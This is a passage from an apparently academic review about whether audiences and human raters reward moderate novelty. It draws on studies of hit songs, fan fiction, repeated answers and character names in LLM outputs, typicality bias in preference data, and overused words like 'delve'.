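A second study of the Hot 100, *Novelty and Cultural Evolution in Modern Popular Music* (O'Toole and Horvát, 2022), seems to confirm the peak, but its method makes the result hard to interpret. O'Toole and Horvát measured how far each of 14,248 songs lay from the average of its genre and year, separately for sound and lyrics, and found that the two measures were unrelated. They report that songs were most likely to spend a long time on the chart when their novelty was slightly below average, by 0.27 to 0.35 standard deviations for sound and 0.14 to 0.18 for lyrics.

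Their calculation appears to estimate how common each combination of novelty and chart success is, not the chance of success at each level of novelty. Suppose 1,000 songs have ordinary novelty, 100 are very novel, and one in ten of each kind succeeds. Then 100 ordinary songs and ten very novel ones succeed, even though novelty made no difference. The reported peaks are close to the median song (0.21 below average for sound and 0.09 below for lyrics), which is roughly where they would be if novelty had no effect.

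### Songs beyond the chart

In *Unique in what sense?*, Yu, Cheung and colleagues (2022) deliberately included songs that few people play. They took 51,411 songs from a collection of lyrics and guitar chords and measured success by Spotify's popularity score, which runs from 0 to 100 and depends mostly on how often and how recently people have played a song. They calculated three kinds of uniqueness for each song by comparing its words, chords and sound with the average for its year.

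Songs with more unusual lyrics were less popular, as were songs with more unusual sound. A 0.1 increase in uniqueness was associated with a drop in popularity of about 4.8% for lyrics and 4.6% for sound. These figures make the two associations look more similar than they are, because uniqueness varies more in lyrics than in sound. For an increase of one standard deviation, the drop is about 3.4% for lyrics and 1.9% for sound. The abstract describes a negative association for every kind of uniqueness, but the main results show none for chords.

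None of the three features produced an inverted U. When Yu and colleagues allowed the relation between uniqueness and popularity to curve, only sound showed a significant bend, and popularity still fell as uniqueness increased. The choice of feature affected whether uniqueness mattered and how much. The results were broadly the same when they compared songs with those from earlier years, or only with popular songs. The comparison with earlier years matters because musicians imitate hits, which could make a successful song look typical of its own year even if it had been original.

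Part of the penalty for unusual lyrics seems to have little to do with novelty itself. Popular songs tend to repeat their words and deal with familiar themes such as love. When Yu and colleagues controlled for repetition, theme and sentiment, the association between unusual lyrics and popularity shrank by more than a quarter, mostly because of repetition. Listeners may like a chorus that repeats one line because it is easy to remember, whether or not they care about its resemblance to other songs.

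These results conflict less with the Billboard study than they first appear to. Most of Yu's songs were never major hits, so much of the variation in their popularity is between songs that found an audience and songs that did not. In the Billboard data, typicality also helped songs find an audience, and being different helped only songs that already had a large one. The comparison is loose, because the two studies used different songs and measured success differently.

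### Choosing a story and enjoying it

Researchers can use fan fiction to separate the decision to read a story from the enjoyment of it. Fans write these stories about characters from existing books, films and television series, and share them free, usually without advertising. Jing and colleagues collected 671,908 stories from the website Archive of Our Own, in 23 fandoms (communities of fans of particular works). The site records how many times people open a story (hits) and how many times readers press a button to show they liked it (kudos).

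Like Haans, they used a topic model with 100 topics. They measured a story's novelty as the distance between its mix of topics and the average mix for stories in the same fandom over the previous six months. As a check, they read some of the stories. Those of low and moderate novelty tended to have common settings and romantic pairings, while the most novel were often strange in form, such as one consisting of the sentence "I am Groot" repeated 437 times.

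Hits, kudos, comments and bookmarks all fell as novelty increased. An increase of 0.1 in novelty was associated with about 11.8% fewer kudos. In models that allowed for a curve, the relationship was U-shaped, with a slight recovery among the most novel stories, although the estimates for those stories are very uncertain.

Kudos per hit, a rough measure of how likely people are to enjoy a story once they have opened it, instead followed an inverted U as novelty increased. Suppose a familiar story gets 1,000 hits and 5% of them lead to kudos, while a moderately novel one gets 600 hits and 7% lead to kudos. The novel story pleases a larger share of its readers but gets only 42 kudos, while the familiar one gets 50. Jing and colleagues conclude that sameness attracts readers and novelty gives them enjoyment, and that attraction has a larger effect on the totals.

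This is the best evidence for the first premise in any of the large data sets, but it has weaknesses. The inverted U appeared only when novelty was measured by topic. With a measure based on individual words, the totals followed much the same pattern, but the peak in kudos per hit disappeared. Kudos per hit is also much lower for stories with many chapters, perhaps because one reader opens them many times, although the models adjust for the number of chapters. Most importantly, readers chose what to open. Those who click on a strange story are probably more tolerant of strangeness than the average reader, so we can't infer from their response how everyone else would have reacted.

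Fan fiction may also favour the familiar more than other writing does, since its readers come for characters they already know. For preference-trained models, this limitation matters less than the difference between attention and enjoyment. If attention can fall as novelty increases while enjoyment rises and then falls, even with the same readers, stories and measure of novelty, then "audiences reward moderate novelty" is too vague to test until we specify whether the reward is attention or enjoyment.

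### Which setting resembles a choice between two texts

A rater is given two answers to compare, so neither has to attract attention in a crowded list or be chosen by a record company for promotion. Rating therefore lacks the stage at which typicality helped songs onto the chart and familiar stories got more hits. It also lacks most of the competition that songs face once they are on the chart, where being different helped. The market studies show that an inverted U can exist, but they provide little evidence about where a rater's preference would peak, or whether it would peak at all.

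Like the raters used in preference training, scientists evaluate quality as part of their work. O'Toole and Horvát cite research finding that very novel scientific work was less likely to gain recognition at first, even when it eventually became highly successful. This is evidence against extreme novelty, but it doesn't show that experts prefer moderately novel work to conventional work. But scientists also choose much of what they read, as fan fiction readers do.

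The rating experiment is the closest match to preference training, because people judge whatever the researcher puts in front of them. Kudos per hit comes next, because it concerns enjoyment after the choice to read. Both sometimes produce an inverted U, but neither peak is robust. The peak in ratings can come from combining people with opposite tastes, and the peak in kudos per hit disappears under a different measure of novelty. Güçlütürk and colleagues discuss a theory in which quick, automatic judgements favour whatever is simple, and a peak can appear only when people are motivated to think further. On that theory, a hurried rater and a careful one could reward different answers.

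These experiments also collected scores, while most preference training uses choices between pairs. Suppose the thirty people who rated the grey patterns had tastes like those in the example, and had instead compared the patterns two at a time, always choosing the one they liked more. In every pair, twenty people would have chosen the simpler pattern and ten the more complex one. The simplest pattern would therefore have beaten every other by two to one, even though the average score is highest at a complexity of 0.33. A reward model trained on those choices would learn to score the simpler pattern higher in every pair.

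Real choices are less consistent, especially when people like both options about equally. If we use the liking scores in the example as rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula, people who prefer simple patterns choose almost at random between complexities of 0 and 0.33, while the others choose 0.33 fairly reliably. The pattern at 0.33 then wins about 53% of the time. Raters with the same divided tastes can therefore reward either the middle or the simple extreme, depending on how consistently each rater chooses the pattern they like more.

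## What it means for model outputs to converge on the familiar

An answer that many models repeat may be an obvious one, like the river, relative to one comparison set but not another. Studies of model outputs use several comparison sets.

### Four comparison sets

When most people call something a cliché, they mean it is familiar from human writing at large. Researchers estimate this familiarity from word counts in large collections of text. They also use surveys and public records to find out what people would choose.

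A base model's probabilities are a related standard, since the model learned them mostly from human writing, but they depend on the prompt. "Oak" can be an unlikely word in general but a very likely one after "Name a tree". A base model can also assign a probability to a whole sentence that nobody has written before, which simple word counts can't do.

Other answers to the same prompt form a much narrower set. They may come from the same model, from other models or from people.

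A reader also compares an answer with the AI text they have already seen, which differs from person to person and grows with use. Somebody who has read fifty AI stories may be tired of a heroine's name that somebody reading their first has no reason to find stale.

An answer can be familiar among model outputs but rare in human writing. When Parikh asked models to pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity", which ranks only 113th by frequency in human writing among the 122 different words the models gave. The base version of OLMo 3.1 32B, an open model, never produced it in 199 attempts, but it was the most common answer after supervised fine-tuning. Readers probably find the word less charming the more chatbots they have asked.

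In the opposite case, an answer is common among people and rare among models. Parikh compared the models with published category norms, for which American students listed as many members of a category as they could. Parikh used only the first item each student gave. Surprisal puts the results on one scale. An answer that makes up a share p of the comparison set has a surprisal of −log₂ p bits, so an answer that makes up half the set has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit.

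| Answer | Share of students | Share of model answers | Surprisal among students | Surprisal among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oak (tree) | 31% | 95% | 1.7 | 0.1 |
| orange (fruit) | 14% | 0.4% | 2.8 | 8.1 |
| tomato (vegetable) | 11% | 0.2% | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| United States (country) | 66% | 0.2% | 0.6 | 8.7 |

"Orange" is a fairly conventional answer from a person but a very unusual one from a model. Unlike some of the other differences, this one has no simple explanation. Most of the students named their own country, and a model has no home country. Tomato is botanically a fruit, so models may be correct to leave it out of the vegetables.

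Parikh scores each model by the average surprisal of its answers relative to those of all the other models. The scores run from 1.00 bit for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 bits for Phi-4. They measure conformity to other models, so a model that always said "orange" would look eccentric.

### Counting one-word answers

Parikh's census used 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree". Nearly all the models answered every prompt eight times, each time in a new conversation. In 28 categories, a single answer made up at least 80% of the answers. In the median category, the most common answer made up 58%. The most varied category was virtues, where the most common answer, "honesty", made up 23%.

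The one-word rule might force models towards obvious answers. When Parikh removed it and took the first answer in each longer reply, oak still made up about 95% of tree answers, while rose fell from 93% to 85% of flower answers. The main exceptions were categories of people. Picasso was the most common answer for painters under the rule and Vincent van Gogh without it, probably because Picasso is the more natural one-word name.

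Even models that don't give the most common answer tend to give the same alternative. When models named a condiment other than ketchup, for example, 91% of the answers were mustard. Answers from the 87 models from major laboratories were slightly more concentrated than those from the full set, so small models don't explain the agreement.

Word frequency explains little of this. The leading answer was the most common word in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is more frequent than "carrot" in human writing, yet models answered "carrot" 92% of the time and "potato" only four times in 828. If models had chosen among the same answers in proportion to word frequency, the leading answers would have averaged 12% of responses instead of 63%. Frequency does have some effect, since common words tended to appear more often than rare ones within a category.

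The base model's probabilities are a better guide. Parikh checked how four base models ranked about six leading answers per category. Each model ranked the eventual favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, compared with 17% by chance. An answer can therefore be typical for the base model and still be far from the most common word in its category.

"Converging on the familiar" combines two claims. The first is that models concentrate on fewer answers than people do, and the evidence for this is strong. The models' most common answer had a larger share than the students' in 18 of 20 categories, with averages of 69% and 36%. To avoid counting a model's repeated answers, Parikh also gave each model a single vote in the 14 categories with full human data. The effective number of answers was then 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people.

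The other claim, that models concentrate on whatever people find most familiar, has much weaker support. Models and students had the same favourite in only five of those 14 categories. The models did mostly stay within the range of human answers, since 92% of their votes went to an answer that at least one student had also given.

The comparison is not a matched experiment, because the norms date from around 2004 and come from a narrow group of students who were making lists. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, which would widen the gap. The early date is useful because none of the students could have copied an answer from a chatbot.

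### Names that are common mainly in AI fiction

Character names give a clearer case of answers that are familiar in model prose and unusual elsewhere. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, generated 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German with 20 models, some of them variants of one another. Each story had to include five pictured objects in a fixed order. The study measures repetition by the chance that two characters drawn at random from a model's stories have the same name. If name *i* occurs c_i times among N characters, that chance is

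Σ c_i(c_i − 1) / (N(N − 1))

For instance, if four of ten characters are called Elara and the other six have different names, the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name is 12/90, or 13%. With ordinary prompts, the average across models was 7.3%, about what it would be if 14 names were used equally often. On average, a model gave its most frequent name to more than a fifth of its characters. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages.

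Most of these are not names that parents choose. In English, Spanish and German, none of the five most common names in the stories was among the top five in official records. Only 52% of the English-language characters had a first name that appears in American records going back to 1880. Models can also overuse names that are popular with parents. In French, Leo topped both lists, but 16.6% of the characters had the name, more than twenty times the share among children (0.7%).

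Human fiction would be a better comparison than birth records, because novelists choose names for effect and fantasy writers may use Elara more often than parents do. Earlier work by Paech and colleagues, which Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite, compared model output with human text and included character names among the features that models greatly overuse. Mozo Quesada and colleagues also report that Hamilton and Mimno traced a recurring combination of Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in one open model's post-training data, so the repetition may have a fairly direct source.

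A reader of a single story can't see this repetition. In a small blind comparison, three annotators judged twelve pairs of stories, one written with ordinary prompts and the other by a method that kept names varied. The majority found the varied names more natural in six pairs and the ordinary ones in two, and the other four were ties. Eight decisions are too few to distinguish a preference from chance, and the comparison doesn't show how someone would react after reading hundreds of such stories.

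### Measuring similarity between longer answers

Researchers can't compare longer answers word for word, because two sentences can express the same idea in different words. Jiang and colleagues used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network assigns to texts so that texts with related meanings get similar lists. They measured the similarity between lists with the cosine, as in the Billboard study.

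Their prompts came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. They used GPT-4o to sort the requests, found 26,070 with no single right answer, and tested models on 100 of these. In the main analysis, 25 models each answered every prompt 50 times. For 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. The baseline, similarity between answers to different prompts, was between 0.1 and 0.2.

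Answers from different models were nearly as similar to one another, with average similarity ranging from 0.71 to 0.82 depending on the pair. Jiang and colleagues also pooled all 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the fifty most alike. If each model had its own distinctive answers, all fifty should come from one model, but on average they came from about eight.

Their best-known example is the metaphor for time. They plotted the embeddings in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the answers vary most. The version of the paper first published in 2025 describes just two main clusters, a large one in which time is a river and a smaller one in which it is a weaver.

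Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed the concentration but not the two clusters. They obtained 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 open-weight models, and used a language model to record what each one compared time to. A river appeared in 90.2%, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in only 3.3%. The plot's two dimensions captured less than a fifth of the variation in these answers, so its apparent two groups could easily be misleading. In their own 750 answers, the less common comparisons included a sculptor, a pickpocket, a fire and a glacier.

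The variety in those 750 answers depends on how we count lists. Five of the fifteen models often replied with several metaphors, and 26 of the 37 images appeared only in such replies. The effective number of images is 1.86 for the single-metaphor answers and rises to 6.23 when every item on every list is counted. Dhingra (2026), in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, distinguishes variety within a single response from variety across repeated responses, and argues that current models tend to favour the first at the expense of the second. A list still gives each user a choice, even if other users receive almost the same one.

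Time is also an unusually favourable example of convergence. Schaeffer and colleagues tried twelve topics, and the most common idea accounted for 68% of sampled metaphors about time but only 23% of those about nature. Only the topic of change had a higher share, at 72%.

### What counts as a high similarity score

The larger disagreement is over the baseline. Two answers to the same prompt share a subject, some vocabulary and usually a format, so they will be far more similar than answers to unrelated prompts even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. To identify different ideas, they had a language model label them and, separately, grouped the embeddings into clusters.

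| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas according to the labels | 0.70 | 20% |
| Same prompt, different clusters | 0.72 | 32% |

A similarity score of 0.8 is therefore very unusual against the original baseline but fairly ordinary against the stricter one. Similarity is also only a modest guide to whether two answers share an idea. When one pair of answers shares an idea and another pair doesn't, the pair that shares an idea scores higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

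Some of the original effect remains. Jiang and colleagues report that 61.2% of pairs exceeded 0.8 under one sampling method, which is 1.9 to 3.1 times the rate for pairs with different ideas. This ratio is rough because the 61.2% describes answers from the same model, while the stricter baseline draws on a pool of 43 models, so most of its pairs probably come from different models. A model's typical length and phrasing could account for part of the gap.

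The finding about eight models also lacks a clear standard for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that fifty answers drawn at random from the pool would come from about 22 of the 25 models. Eight lies between complete separation and complete mixing, and nobody knows what the figure would be for 25 human writers.

Human answers to the same prompts would settle much of this, but they are now hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a pilot with three prompts and discarded it because they suspected that most of the supposedly human answers came from language models.

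### Asking for something different

If models have less common answers available, a different request might bring them out. Jiang and colleagues changed the sampling method instead. They used min-p sampling, which discards continuations far less probable than the top one, so the user can flatten the remaining probabilities without producing nonsense. The answers stayed similar, and the researchers concluded that developers needed to solve the problem in training. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the data from min-p's original evaluation show no gain in diversity, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

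They then tested five alternative wordings on all twelve topics and fifteen models. In one, they told the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they asked it to think of the metaphor most models would produce and choose a different approach. All five wordings spread the embeddings more widely. Among the answers that a language model could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest wordings.

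But the answers did not clearly contain more ideas. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, and the share of unclassifiable answers roughly doubled. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test whether the new metaphors were good. The experiment shows that wording can make a model rely less on its favourite answer, which rebuts the claim that only training can help, but it doesn't show that wording restores the range found in human answers.

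Asking models for something unusual can also produce a new favourite. When Parikh asked 44 models for an unusual fruit, they named 12 different fruits, compared with four when the prompt asked only for a fruit. But 44% of the answers were durian and 34% were rambutan, so durian was a predictable answer even though it is an unusual fruit.

Banning familiar answers had a similar effect on names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave each model a list of its twenty most common names and told it to avoid them. The models almost stopped repeating those names but began repeating new ones. Gemma 3 27B, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The share of English-language characters with a recorded first name fell from 52% to 20%, so the ban made names stranger by human standards without making them properly varied.

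The most effective method asked the model for several sets of names, counted how often each name had already appeared in that model's stories, and rejected the overused ones. The chance of two characters sharing a name fell from 7.3% to 0.4%, while 44% of the English-language characters still had recorded names. A model writing one story normally has no access to the others it has written, but the running count allowed new names to be compared with those already used.

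### What is secure and what depends on the measure

The findings differ both in their comparison sets and in how easily another reasonable choice could change them.

| Finding | Comparison set | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Models agree on one-word answers | Other models' answers | The wording of the prompt |
| Models' one-word answers are less varied than people's | Students' first answers | A broader group, or a matched task |
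| Models overuse certain names | The same model's other stories, and birth records | A comparison with human fiction |
| Most metaphors for time use a river | Other answers to the same prompt | Human answers, or a different topic |
| Longer answers have similar meanings | Answers to other prompts, or different ideas for the same prompt | The similarity measure and its baseline |

Models' tendency to repeat the same one-word answers, names and metaphors for time is well established, because readers can check the counts. The degree to which longer answers converge is much less certain. Even the counts can change greatly with a small change in a prompt's wording. Models named diamond 30% of the time when asked for "a gemstone" and 88% of the time when asked for "a precious stone". A single number for a model's narrowness would therefore mean little without the prompts used to measure it.

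Whether an answer feels fresh may depend on what the reader has already seen, which none of these studies measures. A rater who has never come across the name Elara could choose it for its novelty. Training on that choice could then make the name so common that later readers find it stale. This is the best case for the defender's reply that repeated answers may once have seemed novel.

The reply works less well for oak and the river, which are familiar both in human use and among model answers. It is also incomplete for "serendipity" and Elara, which are uncommon in human use, because these counts don't show that either is near the level of novelty raters like best.

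## What people who rate AI text reward

To test the second premise, we can ask whether raters reward moderate novelty or, as typicality bias implies, simply the most typical text. Counting repeated answers doesn't show what raters like. The evidence comes instead from ratings of chatbot answers, scientific abstracts, short stories, product ideas and quotations, and it is mixed.

### The test for typicality bias

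Zhang and colleagues made the most direct test. They expected raters to favour conventional text partly because of processing fluency, the tendency to judge a statement truer and better when it is easier to take in. They wrote the reward for an answer as

reward = true usefulness + α × log-likelihood + noise

The log-likelihood is the logarithm of the probability that a base model assigns to the answer, and it is used as a measure of typicality. The weight α measures the bias toward typical answers. If α is positive, the more typical of two equally useful answers gets the higher reward.

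Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has one rating for correctness and another for overall helpfulness. They treated correctness as true usefulness and collected 6,874 pairs of answers that had the same prompt and the same correctness rating. They computed each answer's log-likelihood under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B Base and GLM 4.5 Base. They averaged it over the answer's tokens, the words and parts of words that a model processes, because a long answer would otherwise almost always look less typical than a short one. They then used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how well the difference in likelihood predicted which answer had the higher helpfulness rating.

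The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama's likelihoods and 0.65 with GLM's, each with a standard error of 0.07, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The reported odds imply that the likelihood difference had a standard deviation of about 0.6. When two answers differed by that much, tokens in the more typical one were about 1.8 times as probable, and it won about 59% of the time. The paper also gives a larger figure, 17 to 19 percentage points, which is the difference in win rate between an answer one standard deviation ahead of its rival and an answer one standard deviation behind.

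Zhang and colleagues then used all 28,283 pairs of answers to the same prompt and adjusted for differences in correctness instead of matching on it. The weights fell only slightly, to 0.46 and 0.49.

In an appendix, they looked for the same pattern in four more datasets. Most had no separate correctness ratings, so they counted how often the preferred answer was also the more likely one according to a base model, using five base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The rate was always above 50%. In the text they report an excess of 4 to 12 points, but the values in their chart run from 51.6% to 61.7%. The lowest are for OpenAI's TL;DR dataset, in which people chose between summaries. With 2,500 pairs, the margin of error is about two points either way, so 51.6% could be due to chance.

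These extra checks are weaker evidence than the HelpSteer result. GPT-4 made the choices in UltraFeedback, one of the four datasets, so that dataset is not direct evidence of human taste. The counts also don't control for quality. A muddled answer may be both worse and less likely under a base model, because base models learn from a great deal of competent writing. Larger base models generally gave higher rates, as we would expect if they were better at recognising good writing.

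### What matching on correctness leaves out

The HelpSteer comparison controls for correctness but not for other kinds of quality, such as clarity and relevance. Suppose two answers correctly explain how to boil an egg, but one gives the steps in order and the other has clumsy sentences and an irrelevant remark. Raters would probably find the first more helpful, and a base model would probably assign it a higher probability. The estimate of α would then rise even if no rater cared about typicality.

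Length alone could also make α positive if raters prefer fuller answers. A model usually predicts later tokens better than early ones because it has more context, so longer answers may have a higher average likelihood. Style is another possible cause, since numbered lists and stock polite phrases are easy to predict and raters may like them for reasons other than predictability.

Clarity is harder to separate from typicality, because typical text may appeal to raters partly by being easy to read. Raters do prefer clear answers, and training will act on that preference. But it is not typicality bias in the strict sense, which is a preference for more typical text among answers of equal quality.

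Saakyan, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Death of the Novel(ty)*, give a reason to expect this confusion in text written by models. They asked 26 professional writers to read passages of fiction closely and mark whether individual expressions made sense on their own, fitted their context and were novel. Half of the passages in the main study came from *New Yorker* stories, and two open models, OLMo and OLMo-2, wrote the rest. The researchers also measured how rare each expression's word sequences were in the models' training data.

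In the human passages, rare expressions fitted their context as well as common ones. In OLMo-2's passages, an increase of one standard deviation in rarity reduced an expression's odds of fitting by about 38%. The older OLMo showed a smaller drop. A rater who cared only about fit would therefore tend to choose the more typical of two answers from such a model, and would look biased towards typicality. A small follow-up with GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 found an effect in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant.

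Likelihood is also an imperfect measure of what readers find familiar. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) reports only moderate correlations between how low a probability models assigned to metaphors and how novel people found them. It adds that a metaphor may seem novel in an academic text but conventional in fiction.

### Why a straight line cannot find a peak

Even with perfect controls, α could not distinguish typicality bias from a taste for moderate novelty, because it is the slope of a straight line. Suppose the reward is −0.1(t − 1.5)², where t is an answer's typicality in standard deviations from the average answer, so raters like answers best at t = 1.5. If the answers are spread evenly on both sides of the average, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.3. The table shows what the line and the curve predict when two answers differ in typicality by one standard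 deviation.

| Typicality of the two answers | More typical answer wins, straight line | More typical answer wins, peak at 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 and −1 | 57% | 65% |
| −1 and 0 | 57% | 60% |
| 0 and 1 | 57% | 55% |
| 1 and 2 | 57% | 50% |
| 2 and 3 | 57% | 45% |

Only the last row shows a penalty for being too typical. If typicality follows a bell curve, about 2% of answers are more than 2 standard deviations above the mean, so a dataset of thousands of pairs could contain hardly any that show the penalty.

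If raters liked answers of average typicality best, ratings would rise up to that point and fall beyond it, and the slope would be close to zero. The slope is positive, so if HelpSteer's raters have a favourite level of typicality, it is probably higher than that of the average HelpSteer answer. The average HelpSteer answer could still be fairly novel compared with most human writing.

A test for a peak needs a squared term:

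log-odds that A beats B = a(t_A − t_B) + b(t_A² − t_B²) + controls

If raters prefer moderate novelty, b should be negative and the peak, at −a/(2b), should fall well inside the range of answers tested. In the example, a is 0.3 and b is −0.1, so the peak is at 1.5. A negative b alone is not enough to establish this preference, because b can also be negative when the reward rises and then levels off. The researcher would have to show separately that the reward falls on both sides of the peak.

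The answers would need to range from the most predictable to the very strange, with plenty of pairs at each end. Other judges could first score them for accuracy, clarity and fit, so that the researcher could compare answers of similar quality, length and layout. Each rater would have to judge enough pairs for the researcher to estimate that person's own curve. Otherwise, people with opposite tastes could produce a peak in the average, as they did with the grey patterns in Güçlütürk and colleagues' experiment. The researcher would also have to choose the comparison set in advance.

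### Words that win until readers notice them

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer the words that tuned models overuse. They gave the base and tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of nearly 10,000 medical abstracts from 2020 and compared the continuations. The tuned model used "nuanced" 51 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model. It also used "underscore", "firstly" and "reliance" more often. In total, it used 814 words significantly more than the base model did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than humans did.

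They then had the tuned model write 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts. They scored each version by its overused words, giving more weight to words whose use had grown most, and threw out any version with a notorious word such as "delve" or "realm". From the rest, they chose 30 pairs. The two versions in each pair described the same research at about the same length, but one had many more overused words.

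AI companies often recruit raters in the Global South, so Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people there, mostly in Africa. Many failed the attention checks. The remaining participants made 4,039 choices between two versions, and chose the one with many overused words 52.4% of the time.

This preference is small, equivalent to a reward difference of about 0.1 in the Bradley-Terry formula, and less certain than the main significance test suggests. That test treats all 4,039 choices as independent, although each participant made as many as twenty of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the significance level they report from it tests the preference against zero instead of the 50% expected from an even split. By that model's figures, the 52.4% preference is about one and a half standard errors above 50%, a difference that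 could easily be chance.

If the preference is real, it doesn't fit typicality bias well. The overused words were rarer in the base model's text and in human abstracts, so raters who liked them were not simply choosing the text most typical of a base model. Juzek and Ward suggest that people who skim unfamiliar text may treat certain words as a sign of quality. Such a rater might like "underscore" because it sounds scholarly. Raters might also have liked other stylistic features of the preferred versions.

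Raters chose versions containing "nuanced" 46.6% of the time, compared with 54.5% for the versions rich in overused words in the other pairs. The versions with "nuanced" also had especially high scores for overused words, so the pattern could be an inverted U, in which a few such words help and too many hurt. But raters may just dislike "nuanced", which had the largest increase of any word, so that a single use raised a version's score a great deal. Juzek and Ward noticed the difference only after collecting the data and say that it needs further testing.

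An earlier experiment found a similar penalty. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had ChatGPT-3.5 write abstracts with and without words it was known to overuse, and showed pairs of them to participants in India. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants chose the version without overused words about 58% of the time. In the other pairs, they slightly favored the version with overused words, but the difference was not significant. The experiment produced only 607 relevant choices, and forcing ChatGPT to use particular words may also have made some abstracts worse.

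Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already knew "delve" as a mark of AI writing. If so, they rejected the word because it was too familiar from chatbots, even though it was rare in human abstracts. Plotting their preferences against human word frequency would then wrongly suggest that they rejected it for being too novel.

### Stories and product ideas

Klinge, Ortlieb and Koller (2026), in *LLMs Generate Kitsch*, argue that models tend to write kitsch, meaning competent but conventional work that appeals to widely shared emotions. They draw on the hedonic fluency model, a psychological theory that people like things more the faster they can process them. The theory conflicts directly with the inverted U because it predicts that liking never falls as processing gets easier.

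Researchers took ten winning stories of about 500 words from a flash fiction competition. GPT-4o summarised the premise of each story, then wrote a new one from that premise without seeing the original. The researchers showed the pairs to 101 people without telling them who had written which story. When asked which story in a pair they enjoyed more, people chose GPT-4o's in 67% of 505 votes.

Participants also chose one of four definitions of kitsch and said which story was kitschier. Among those who defined it as easy and instantly accessible writing, 80% enjoyed the model's story more when they thought it was kitschier, compared with 52% when they thought the human story was. For people who defined kitsch as bad art, the figures were 29% and 91%. People seldom enjoy what they consider bad, so the second contrast is unsurprising. The first is better evidence that readers like accessible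 writing, although only 17 people chose that definition.

Klinge and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which readers liked ChatGPT's poems more than poems by human poets, apparently because they were more straightforward. Both results are consistent with a preference for the typical, but neither separates it from other preferences. One pair of stories is about a father who loses his daughter because of his drinking. In the human version, other parents hurry their children away from him, while the model's version ends with him resolving to change. A reader could prefer that ending because it is hopeful, even if it were less common in fiction.

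The experiment also doesn't show that expert judges and ordinary readers disagree. The competition's jury chose the human stories over other entries, but it never compared them with GPT-4o's versions.

Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, measured appeal and novelty separately. They used 200 ideas that business students proposed in 2021, before chatbots were common, for products that would cost college students no more than $50. GPT-4 produced another 200, half of them after seeing six ideas that had done well in earlier classes. College-age Americans rated how likely they were to buy each product, and a different group rated how novel it was compared with products they had seen.

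| Source of ideas | Average purchase intent | Average novelty |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 40.4% | 40.6% |
| GPT-4 without examples | 46.4% | 36.7% |
| GPT-4 with examples | 49.3% | 36.1% |

Novelty and purchase intent were barely correlated across the 400 individual ideas (−0.08, not significant), so the averages are weak evidence that buyers preferred less novel ideas. Buyers may have preferred GPT-4's ideas because they were more useful, even though they were also slightly less novel. Better writing doesn't seem to explain the preference, since GPT-4's rewordings of the students' ideas did not significantly change purchase intent.

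A correlation near zero is also ambiguous, because novelty might not matter to buyers, or they might like ideas of average novelty best, in which case the rising and falling halves of the curve would cancel. Different people scored the ideas for appeal and for novelty, so these data are well suited to a test for curvature.

Student ideas that were further in meaning from the nearest GPT-4 idea had lower purchase intent, by about 2.9 percentage points for each 0.1 increase in distance. But this distance did not significantly predict how novel people found an idea, so this is not clear evidence that people penalized novelty. GPT-4's ideas may cluster around needs that many students have, and a student idea far from all of them may solve a problem that few people care about.

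### When readers choose the unexpected

Novelty does better when expert writers judge prose. Saakyan and colleagues had GPT-5 pick out the novel expressions in pairs of passages, adjusted the counts for length, and checked whether the counts predicted which passage people had preferred. In one set of 450 comparisons, three expert writers had judged pairs of imitations of famous authors, one by a trained writer and the other by a language model. They tended to prefer the passage with more novel expressions (odds ratio 1.88, where 1 would mean no effect).

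A second set of the same size came from LMArena, a website where members of the public compare answers from two models. In this set, novelty had an odds ratio of 1.24, just short of significance. Expressions that did not fit their context reduced a text's chance of winning, with an odds ratio of 0.77, but had no detectable effect on the experts' choices.

The experts and the public read different kinds of text, so their choices don't show whether experts value novelty more. The experts always compared a person's writing with a model's. In the main study, the odds that an expression counted as creative were about twice as high for human writing as for the models' writing. If experts prefer human writing for its structure or characters, novel expressions could predict their choices without causing them. The difference between the two odds ratios could also be due to chance. GPT-5 identified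 poorly fitting expressions much less accurately than novel ones, so the experts may have cared about fit in ways that its scores missed.

In the main study, an expression counted as creative only if a writer found it novel, sensible and suited to its context. Expressions with rarer wording were more likely to meet that standard, but only about 9% of judgements on the rarest quarter of expressions classed them as creative. Some creative expressions used common word sequences, such as "Even when you're here, you're not here", which one writer praised for showing a narrator's emotional distance.

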